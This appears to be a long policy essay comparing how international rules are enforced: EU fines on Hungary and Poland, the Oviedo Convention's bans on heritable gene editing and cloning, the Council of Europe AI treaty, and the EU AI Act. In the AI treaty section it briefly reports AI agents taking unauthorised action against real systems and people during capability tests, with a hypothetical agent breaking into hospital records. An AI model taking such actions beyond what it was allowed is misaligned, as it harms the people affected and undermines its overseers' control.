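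A separate fine against Hungary remained in force after Orbán left office. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was illegally deporting migrants and preventing people from applying for asylum. Hungary continued to do so, and in June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day. The Commission had proposed a daily penalty of about €16,000. According to TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws*, the judges found that Hungary was deliberately evading EU law and called the breach unprecedented and exceptionally serious.

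The total had reached €930 million by June 2026, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. At the same rate, it would have passed €1.1 billion by December. The duty to pay rests with the state, so a change of government does not end it, as Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Orbán, pointed out in *Migration* (2026). Magyar asked his European partners for help but wanted to keep strict border controls. On 2 December an MP from his party said the fine could end soon, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

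### Whether penalties work before an election

Penalties sometimes change governments' conduct. Poland stopped logging under the threat of a fine, and Hungary changed its judicial laws in 2023 to recover about €10 billion. Neither concession threatened the government's hold on power. The demands that the two governments resisted carried more political risk. Closing the Turów mine would have eliminated jobs and reduced Poland's electricity supply, and Orbán had built much of his appeal on keeping migrants out.

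The amount also matters. A penalty of €1 million a day costs Hungary about €365 million a year, less than 0.2% of its GDP, which a government can treat as the price of a popular policy. The €18 billion at stake in 2025 was nearly 9% of GDP.

The other claim is that governments mostly hold out until voters replace them. Poland and Hungary fit this claim on judicial independence and corruption, since the largest releases of money followed elections. Hungary's asylum policy does not fit, because the daily fine was still accruing more than seven months after the vote. Magyar had won on a promise to recover EU money, but he had not promised to relax border controls. A new government is likely to end a breach that its own supporters object to, but much less likely to end one they approve of.

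It is harder to say whether frozen funds helped cause the election results. After years of economic stagnation, Magyar could offer voters the blocked money, much as Mečiar's opponents in Slovakia had offered EU membership in 1998. But corruption and sixteen years in office also hurt Orbán, and Law and Justice lost in Poland after high inflation and a near-total ban on abortion. Two elections are too few to separate these causes.

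### Taking the fine out of EU payments

Poland refused to pay its fines over Turów and the disciplinary chamber, so the Commission deducted them from Poland's EU funds. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the deductions for the Turów fine in 2024. The Commission is collecting Hungary's asylum fine in the same way. A government therefore cannot avoid a fine by refusing to transfer the money, which is how Russia has avoided paying the compensation it owes under the European Convention on Human Rights.

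Every member state receives some EU money, if only farm subsidies, so the Commission can collect a fine even from Germany by deducting it from those payments. Freezing funds is a much weaker threat against a rich state that pays in more than it gets back. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work, do not depend on the EU budget, so the Commission would have no payments to deduct from or freeze if either government broke an AI treaty. It could fine their companies under the AI Act, but that would not make the governments comply.

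## The Oviedo Convention: treaty limits on human genetic research

The EU can collect fines from its members because it pays them money that it can withhold. The Council of Europe has no such payments to withhold, and its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine sets no fines for governments. Yet the convention is one of the few treaties in force that ban certain kinds of scientific work outright. People usually call it the Oviedo Convention, after the Spanish city where 21 governments signed it on 4 April 1997.

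### Two bans

European justice ministers asked for a treaty on biomedicine in 1990, when genetics was advancing quickly and national laws differed. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997) describes a fear that misuse of genetics could endanger the human species as well as individuals. The worst prospect was that someone would design individuals or whole groups to have chosen characteristics.

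Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997) allows an intervention on the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if its aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor may edit a patient's blood cells, because the patient's children will not inherit the change. But nobody may edit an embryo that is to become a child, even to remove a fatal disease. The article does not forbid accidental changes, so a cancer patient can have radiotherapy that may damage his sperm.

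The ban goes much further than the fear of designed people would require, since it also rules out heritable edits to cure inherited disease. States gave up little by accepting this in 1997, because nobody could edit an embryo reliably.

Article 18 covers research on embryos in the laboratory. Governments disagreed about whether to allow it at all, so the treaty leaves that decision to national law and requires "adequate protection" of the embryo wherever the law allows such research. A country can let scientists study embryos left over from fertility treatment, but the treaty prohibits creating embryos for research.

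States may restrict many of the treaty's protections, including Article 18, for reasons such as public safety or public health, but they may not restrict Article 13 on any of these grounds. The drafters excluded both national security and war from the permitted reasons. This is unusual. Euratom's inspectors cannot check military material, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which exempts most research, also makes allowances for national security. Governments probably accepted the lack of a security exception here because none of them saw a military use for altering people's descendants.

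### The cloning protocol

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments had already settled the text of the Oviedo Convention, which does not mention cloning. They then negotiated a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings and opened it for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement. Nineteen states signed that day.

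They could work this fast partly because the ban was narrow. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998), "identical" means having the same genes in the cell nucleus. The ban covers splitting an embryo and the method that produced Dolly, in which scientists put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. It does not cover cloning cells and tissue for medicine, and the drafters left the harder question of cloning embryonic cells to a later protocol on embryos.

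They also left each country to define "human being". The Netherlands declared on signing that it understood the term to mean only someone who has been born. On that reading, a scientist who cloned an embryo but never tried to start a pregnancy would not break the protocol. Governments that disagreed about embryos could therefore sign the same text without settling their disagreement.

The treaty's geographical limits were obvious from the start. When the protocol opened for signature, an American named Richard Seed was promising to clone people. He said he would move to Tijuana, Mexico, if the US Congress stopped him, according to the Minnesota Daily's *European countries sign ban on human cloning*.

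### Too strict for London, too lax for Berlin

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that 31 states had ratified the Oviedo Convention by 14 November 2025. Six more had signed without ratifying: Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. The other nine members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom and Germany, had not signed. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States took part in the drafting and could have signed, but none did. Twenty-four states had ratified the cloning protocol, and nine more had signed without ratifying.

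The table compares six European countries' treaty status with their own laws on creating embryos for research.

| Country | Convention | Cloning protocol | Creating embryos for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ratified 2011 | Signed only | Banned |
| Spain | Ratified 1999 | Ratified 2000 | Banned, but cloning techniques allowed for stem cells |
| Sweden | Signed only | Signed only | Allowed |
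| Belgium | Not signed | Not signed | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | Not signed | Not signed | Allowed |
| Germany | Not signed | Not signed | Banned |

The usual explanation for Britain's absence is Article 18, which prohibits creating embryos for research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 lets British scientists do this under licence. The Minnesota Daily reported that Britain thought even the cloning protocol was too rigid.

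Ministers gave Parliament vaguer reasons. In 1998, according to Hansard, they were still consulting on research involving people who lacked mental capacity. In Hansard (2000), they cited devolution, which had split responsibility for the treaty's subjects between London and the new governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In Hansard (2004), a health minister said domestic policy had to be settled first. A later answer on Parallel Parliament, given while Britain was still in the EU, again mentioned complexity and devolved powers.

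Article 36 lets a state make a reservation where the treaty conflicts with a law it already has, so Britain could have joined and kept its 1990 act. The treaty's strictness alone therefore does not explain the refusal. But a reservation protects only the laws in force when the state makes it. In 2001 Parliament widened the purposes of embryo research to include work with cloned embryos, and in 2015 it allowed mitochondrial donation, which gives a child a small amount of DNA from a second woman. A government that expected its science and law to keep changing had good reason not to join a treaty that could block later changes. This is only a plausible reading, because the ministers did not mention it in their answers.

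The British government supported a ban on cloning people, but it could not sign the protocol because only states that had signed the main convention were eligible, as a minister explained in Hansard (1999). By attaching a popular ban to a broad and disputed treaty, governments lost the signature of the country where Dolly was born. A health department spokeswoman told The Independent that British law already prohibited human cloning. In November 2001, however, a judge ruled that the 1990 act did not cover embryos made by the method used to create Dolly, and Parliament rushed through a specific ban within weeks.

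That minister was answering a question about French President Jacques Chirac, who had criticised countries outside the protocol as potential havens for cloning. France signed the protocol on the first day but has never ratified it. It banned human cloning through its own law in 2004, with a penalty of up to thirty years in prison.

Germany objected for the opposite reason. According to the Bundestag, the German parliament, critics thought the treaty's ethical limits were too weak, especially on research involving people who cannot consent. Article 17 allows such research even when it cannot help the person directly, but only if the risk and burden are minimal, as with a single blood sample from a child. Many Germans found even this hard to accept in a country where Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners and disabled people.

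The treaty's German supporters pointed out that joining would not have forced Germany to loosen its law, because Article 27 lets any state protect people more strictly than the treaty does. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, reports that most ethicists and legal experts considered the wider criticism mistaken. Opponents could still reasonably fear that a weaker European standard would be used to argue for weakening German law. Since August 2004, Germany has allowed some research on minors, which makes its original objection less convincing today.

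These absences left a large gap, because Britain was the leading European country for embryo research, and Germany, the United States and Japan were among the world's largest funders of biology. Some of the work that Germany prohibited continued abroad, and German scientists could use the results. Burgermeister notes in *Germany reacts to UK clone nod* that German law forbade the production of human embryonic stem cells but allowed some research on imported cells.

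### Enforcement without a case of its own

The treaty relies on national law for enforcement. Each party must provide courts that can stop a violation at short notice, fair compensation for people harmed, and "appropriate sanctions". The treaty does not specify the sanctions, and the only guidance, in the explanatory report, is that they should be necessary and proportionate to the offence. A researcher who breaks the rules therefore answers to a national prosecutor or medical regulator, if the country has given that body the power to act.

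The Secretary General of the Council of Europe can ask any party to explain how its law implements the treaty, but no inspectors check the answer. A party can leave on three months' notice, half the notice required by the European Convention on Human Rights.

The human rights court in Strasbourg can give advisory opinions on the treaty's meaning if a party's government or the Council of Europe's bioethics committee asks, but no individual can bring a case under the treaty. In a Bundestag paper on the draft, German critics complained that neither injured patients nor disability organisations would be able to take violations to the Court. On this point, they wanted a stronger treaty than governments were prepared to sign.

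The advisory procedure has produced very little. In its first request, in December 2019, the committee asked what safeguards states must provide when they treat people with mental disorders against their will. The Court declined to answer in September 2021. It accepted that it could in principle give opinions on the treaty, but held that the drafters had deliberately left these safeguards to each state.

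The treaty has had more influence on ordinary human rights cases. If a violation of the Oviedo Convention also violates the European Convention on Human Rights, the victim can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court also uses the Oviedo Convention as evidence of what European states consider acceptable, even in cases against states that have not joined it. Seatzu, a legal scholar, points out that very few papers have studied this influence.

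In *Glass v. the United Kingdom* (2004), British doctors had given a severely disabled boy a strong painkiller against his mother's wishes. The Court ruled against Britain because the hospital should have asked a judge first. It also found the British rules on consent consistent with the Oviedo Convention, although Britain had not signed it.

*Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) came closer to research. Adelina Parrillo had five frozen embryos from fertility treatment, and after her partner died she wanted to donate them to science, which Italian law did not allow. The Court found by 16 votes to 1 that Italy had not violated her right to private life, because European countries disagreed so much about embryos that each had a wide margin of appreciation. It mentioned Article 18, which bans creating embryos for research, as an example of a European limit meant to curb excesses. But the case was about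 whether a country could be stricter than the treaty, and Italy had not ratified it. None of the Court's leading judgments depends on Article 13.

### After CRISPR and the births in China

From 2012 the CRISPR technique let scientists cut DNA at a chosen place cheaply and fairly accurately. In April 2015 a Chinese team published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Researchers in Sweden, the United States and Britain soon did similar work, also without starting pregnancies. None of these four countries is a party to the Oviedo Convention.

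In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The Oviedo Convention did not apply because China is not a party to it. The convention requires parties to have sanctions in place for violations, and China had none specific to embryo editing at the time.

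By then some ethicists were arguing that Article 13 was out of date. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, had concluded that heritable editing could be morally acceptable if it served the future child's welfare and did not increase social division. Critics of the ban object that forbidding every heritable change treats curing a deadly disease the same as making a child taller. Defenders reply that the child cannot consent and that mistakes would pass to later generations. They add that most couples at risk can already test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so the benefit of editing would be small.

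It was also uncertain whether Article 13 covered laboratory research, which its text does not mention. The explanatory report says that scientists may modify sperm or eggs outside the body if the cells will not be used for procreation and an ethics body or regulator approves, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined the article and decided that the conditions for changing it were not met. Its clarifications, published in 2022, in substance confirmed that Article 13 does not stop laboratory research as long as nobody uses the edited cells or embryos to start a pregnancy, though such research must still respect Article 18. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group that opposes heritable editing, welcomed the result in *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* as proof that the ban was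 not out of date. The decision falls short of proof, because the committee's members may have agreed only that the technique was still unsafe. Governments have not amended the article since.

### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

Much of the evidence suggests that the parties promised what they already intended to do. When they joined, Denmark, Norway and Croatia made reservations to let children donate bone marrow to a parent, and Armenia made one to keep a rule that lets parents with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. No party made a reservation to Article 13 or Article 18, so none claimed to have a law that conflicted with either ban. Most countries whose laws allowed scientists to create embryos did not join.

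The ban on heritable editing did not depend on the treaty either. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that Britain and Germany both prohibit it through national law. Germany has done so since 1991, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, which is more than the treaty would have required.

Parties that wanted more freedom could sometimes get it through definitions. Spain's 2007 law on biomedical research bans the creation of embryos for experiments but lets scientists transfer a nucleus into an egg to obtain stem cells, on the view that this does not create an embryo in the prohibited sense. Greece is also a party to the treaty, and in 2019 a clinic in Athens announced the birth of a boy after replacing the mitochondria in his mother's egg with a donor's. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 covers this technique, because it replaces whole mitochondria but leaves the nuclear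 genes unchanged. No European body intervened to settle the question.

The treaty may have had more effect on later choices. In 2021 France relaxed its law so that scientists could edit the genes of surplus embryos, but it kept the bans on creating embryos for research and on changing descendants' genomes. To drop either ban, France would have had to leave the treaty or persuade others to amend it. This looks like mild lock-in, although French politicians may have wanted to keep both bans anyway.

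The bans on heritable editing and on creating embryos for research differ in how much they asked countries to give up. Heritable editing had almost no commercial value in 1997 and has little now, because embryo testing meets most of the same need. Most people also disliked the idea, for religious or secular reasons. Many countries, both inside and outside the treaty, therefore prohibited it. Creating embryos was already useful for studying fertility, and later for studying stem cells, and people disagreed about whether it was wrong. The treaty failed to bind the countries that most wanted to do this research. A limit on training frontier AI models would face a harder version of this problem, because the models are worth far more to companies and governments than research embryos were.

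## The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Oviedo Convention had banned some research outright, and the countries that most wanted to do that research did not join. The AI treaty's requirements are much looser, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed it. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

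### Who negotiated it, and what they gave up

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Committee of Ministers asked for a treaty of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted it between 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states and the EU took part, along with eleven others: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that no state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia (including China) negotiated the treaty.

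The non-member states were formally observers, but they could sign the treaty, and the Europeans wanted them to. A treaty without the United States would have left out most of the leading developers.

The biggest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. According to press reports during the talks, the United States and some of its allies wanted it to bind public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to business. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered from the start. In the final text, every party must address the risks that companies create, but it can choose how.

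Some of the convention's wording appears to have been written for the United States, although the official documents do not show which government asked for which concession. Article 18, on children and people with disabilities, refers to each party's domestic law as well as its international obligations. The explanatory report says the drafters added the reference to domestic law for states that had not ratified the UN conventions on those subjects. The United States has ratified neither, and it is the only UN member not party to the convention on children's rights.

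Article 33 lets a federal state limit what it promises on behalf of its regions, as long as the treaty applies to its central government. The United States had made a similar reservation when it joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention.

Negotiators bargained even over the preamble. A draft from December 2023, published by the Council of Europe, still contained rival versions of a passage on privacy. The final version refers to privacy rights "as applicable", so it does not imply that every party already owes its people the same protection.

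The drafters also agreed that the treaty would create no new human rights obligations. It applies each state's existing duties to a new technology, so a state with few such duties takes on less.

American pressure may not fully explain the treaty's softer treatment of companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating within the Council of Europe affected how the treaty covers public and private bodies. Human rights treaties have traditionally dealt with what governments do, and with companies mostly through a government's duty to protect people from them. A Council of Europe treaty might therefore have started with public bodies even without American pressure.

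### Article 3 and its exemptions

Under Article 3, a party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a welfare ministry hires a firm to assess claims with an AI system, the treaty covers the firm's work.

For all other private activity, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. This resembles the optional clauses of 1950, except that a state cannot stay silent. But it can change its declaration at any time, and the treaty does not require the change to be towards stricter rules. A government could therefore apply the full treaty to companies and later switch to voluntary measures without withdrawing.

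Besides national defence, the treaty exempts activities that protect national security, whoever carries them out, although they must still respect international law. It still covers ordinary police work, and it covers systems with both civilian and security uses to the extent that their intended use is civilian. This rule is sensible for a face-recognition tool but harder to apply to a frontier model, because a single training run produces the model for every later use, and a government could say that the run served national security.

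The exemption for research matters most for frontier development. It covers systems not yet "made available for use". The treaty does not define that phrase, but a company training a new model would normally be exempt.

Recent accidents show when the exception for testing that could interfere with people's rights might apply. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. If an agent under test broke into a hospital's records, the test would clearly affect people's privacy, and the exemption would no longer cover it. The treaty would apply because of the harm to those people, but the training that gave the agent its abilities might stay exempt.

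### Seven principles and a possible ban

The treaty sets out seven principles in Articles 7 to 13, and its wording is weakest on those closest to the technical safety of a model. Parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures on human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. On the reliability of AI systems, they must take measures only "as appropriate", and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. On safe innovation, the treaty merely calls on parties to allow supervised settings for developing and testing AI.

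Article 16 is more demanding. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before anyone first uses a system and again after a significant change. Because testing is required only "where appropriate", a state could base a strict testing law on the article or decide that testing was rarely needed.

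Article 16(4) also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each party decides both which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response, so a party can comply by making the assessment and banning nothing.

The provision also concerns uses of AI, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour. It does not require governments to consider whether a company should train a particular model. The Oviedo Convention, by contrast, bans heritable gene editing itself, and a party cannot escape the ban by deciding the risk is acceptable.

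### Reports to other governments

No court supervises the AI treaty, and the treaty provides no way to complain to an international body about a violation. Article 14 lets people harmed by an AI system complain to "competent authorities", meaning those of their own country. States must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them to.

Each party must appoint at least one independent body to oversee compliance. The explanatory report allows this to be a unit within a government department that supervises AI, which is a loose standard of independence. This arrangement could work if the unit has legal protection from ministers, but the treaty does not specify what protection it needs.

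Governments check on one another through a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, which parties should consider in good faith. It has no fixed timetable for meetings and no express power to declare that a state has broken the treaty. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept. Any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

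The Committee of Ministers also relies on governments to supervise each other when it follows up human rights judgments, but it starts from a court's finding that a state has done something wrong, while the Conference will have only the governments' own reports.

A person in a Council of Europe state can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg if an AI system has led to a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges might then cite the AI treaty as evidence of European standards, as they have cited the Oviedo Convention. Applying to the Court would not help anyone in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside its jurisdiction.

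### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry for the Council of Europe treaty, listed 21 signatories.

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine |
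| September 2025 to June 2026 | Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the signatories include all members of the G7. France, Germany and Italy count only through the EU's signature, since no EU member state has signed separately. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the text have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

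*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that no signatory had ratified the treaty by March 2026, so the claim on some web pages that it came into force in 2025 is wrong. The EU became the first signatory to ratify it on 15 May 2026, at the ministerial meeting in Chişinău that also produced the declaration on migration.

The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. If the EU's 27 member states continue to leave the treaty to the EU, the three must come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe, 15 of which have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification, so if that ratification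 came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Five ratifications is a low threshold. Liechtenstein, San Marino, Andorra and Iceland could bring the treaty into force for themselves and the EU without binding any of the other states that signed.

The European Parliament consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU gave up very little by ratifying. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the AI Act and related EU laws already set a higher standard. EU member states will still apply EU law between themselves on the subjects the treaty covers.

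### Three declarations about companies

By October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had declared how they would deal with companies. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to do so.

Norway made the broadest promise, to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to "activities of private actors" without further qualification. The EU promised to apply them through the AI Act, but only to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Its declaration does not mention companies that only develop a system, though the EU may still cover development, since other EU laws may also contribute.

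Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not say what they would be. This caution is understandable while the country is at war, and a future government can replace the declaration with a stronger one. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility when his country signed, according to the news site Meta.mk.

The United States' choice would matter most. If it ratified and chose voluntary measures, it could comply without passing a law regulating AI companies, provided the measures addressed the risks. Because no court could rule on whether they did, the United States' own view would probably prevail.

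### Nothing specific to the most capable models

Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. They looked for rules directed at general-purpose AI and found none in the treaty, which defines AI systems and treats their risks in general terms. It mentions neither loss of human control over AI nor AI help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the two dangers that the researchers treated as specific to advanced general-purpose models. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the treaty, and the researchers concluded that doing so gave them no duties directed at such models.

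The treaty's ordinary duties apply if a tax office uses a general-purpose model to decide whom to audit, because the model is then part of an AI system used by a public authority. But no duty depends on how capable a model is, so a developer does not have to do more under the treaty when it trains a more powerful one.

The study, a working paper, found that no jurisdiction in its sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. The treaty lets parties rely on laws they already have, so most of these governments could ratify it without adding such a requirement.

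### What the cybercrime convention offered

The United States has ratified a Council of Europe technology treaty before. It helped negotiate the Convention on Cybercrime, along with Canada, Japan and South Africa. Governments signed the convention in Budapest in November 2001, and the United States ratified it in September 2006. The convention had 76 parties at a more recent count, up from the 68 mentioned earlier.

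The parties to the Budapest Convention agree to criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud in their own law, and to give their police certain powers to secure electronic evidence. In return, they get help from each other. For example, Japanese police investigating a fraud may find that the suspect's emails are on a server in California. A formal request for the emails can take months, and the suspect may delete them before then. Under the convention, Japan can ask the United States to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while the request goes through. Each party runs a 24-hour contact point for such emergencies.

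A state outside the convention has no right to this help, and joining becomes more useful as more states join. The Council of Europe also trains police and judges in countries that want to join, which matters to poorer countries. Joining required little change from the United States because its laws already met the requirements, and the administration told the Senate that no new legislation was necessary.

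Despite the benefit of mutual help, Russia refused to join, objecting to a clause that in some cases lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

The AI treaty requires about as little of the states that join, but it offers them much less. Under Article 25, parties are to exchange useful information about AI "as appropriate", including about risks that arise in research. This could be valuable to a government with no frontier developer of its own. But the same article encourages parties to include states that have not joined, so a government could receive some of the information without ratifying. The treaty gives its parties no access to markets, chips or models, and those from outside the Council of Europe must contribute to the cost of the Conference.

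The remaining benefits of joining are mostly reputation and a say in how the treaty develops. Those may be enough for some European governments. Seven of the 15 Council of Europe states that have signed are candidates for EU membership, and following the EU's lead on AI may help them look like good candidates. The American government has no such incentive. Signing is quick, but ratifying a treaty in the United States requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and a president has little reason to seek them for a treaty that brings so little in return. The weak terms that made the treaty easy to sign may be one reason so few signatories have ratified it.

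### Could later protocols make it stronger?

The drafters expected to add to the treaty later, and the explanatory report suggests using protocols for major changes. On this view, governments should first agree on definitions and a place to meet, then take on stricter duties once they trust each other and know more about the risks.

The best precedent is outside Europe's institutions. In 1985 governments agreed a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and eventually every UN member joined it. The Council of Europe can also work quickly, as it did with the protocol on human cloning. But its human rights system was optional for more than four decades before it became compulsory.

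But the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so staying out was costly. Scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and industry was starting to develop substitutes for the banned chemicals. The AI treaty has no trade measures, and a developer has no harmless substitute for training a more capable model.

A protocol also binds only the states that ratify it, and the history of the cybercrime convention is discouraging. In 2003 the Council of Europe added a protocol against racist material online, and the United States stayed out because its constitution protects much of that speech. When the Council of Europe opened another protocol in 2022, which helped US police by speeding up access to electronic evidence, the United States signed on the first day. A protocol limiting the training of frontier models would be much more like the 2003 one.

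Amending the main text would avoid this, because an amendment takes effect for every party at once. But every party must accept it first, so any one of them could block it. Protocols can also be slow to take effect. The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2018 to update its 1981 data-protection convention, and it was still not in force at the start of 2025.

Nor could a protocol easily cover military AI, however willing the parties became, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence.

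A weak first treaty can do harm if governments point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. It is hard to show that this has happened with AI, since the same governments might otherwise have agreed on nothing. The case for starting weak would be much stronger if the United States had ratified, because then at least one government with frontier developers under its control would be in the Conference when the parties discussed a protocol. A protocol that made the exchange of information in Article 25 compulsory for dangerous test results would be a more realistic first step than a limit on training. It would cost developers less, and it would give governments a reason to join if the parties shared the results only with each other.

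## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Unlike the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties for more capable models. Since August 2025, a company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU has had to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. Most of these companies are American, so the 27 governments that accepted the law were mainly regulating other countries' industries. France and Germany had young AI companies of their own, and together with Italy they tried to keep binding rules on models out of the Act.

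### A law about products

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the successor to the single-market article of 1986, so no government had a veto. This legal basis also led the drafters to write a law about things people sell and use, which later made it unclear how far the Act covers training.

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, and set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no special rules for general-purpose models. National ministers agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the European Parliament agreed its own position in June 2023, its members wanted direct duties for the companies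 that trained large models. A single model could now write poems, screen applicants and help with code, so rules based on purpose alone no longer covered the companies with the most control over it.

### The resistance of late 2023

By the autumn of 2023 negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on the models themselves. Their joint paper, which Reuters reported on the 18th, proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied AI, not from the technology.

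France and Germany had an industrial interest in opposing the rules. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were Europe's best-known developers of large models, and both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so industrial interest explains its position less well. Opponents of an exemption replied that if the law spared model developers, the whole burden would fall on the smaller European companies that built products on their models. Those companies could not see or fix faults in a model they had bought.

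The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and providers of the most capable models would have further duties. A provider could show that it met these duties by following a code of practice. The code was the part of the deal closest to what the three governments had wanted, although they had wanted it to replace legal duties. The threshold for the stricter tier also helped them, because it probably covered only a few of the largest American models at the time and none of Mistral's.

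President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the law with the support of any fourth state, but they would have lost the whole Act a few months before European elections. The ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text on 2 February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company described as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies. Parliament approved the text in March and the Council in May.

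The governments' internal papers are not public, so any account of why they conceded is partly guesswork. But the final rules placed little burden on European developers, which alone could explain much of the governments' decision.

### What governments kept for themselves

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act still applies to the public version of a model that a company also sells to an army.

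The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which take frontier developers months. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but governments gave the supervision of general-purpose model providers to the Commission's AI Office. Having one supervisor for the whole EU avoids delays like those in the Irish data protection cases.

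### What providers must do

A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* sets out. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

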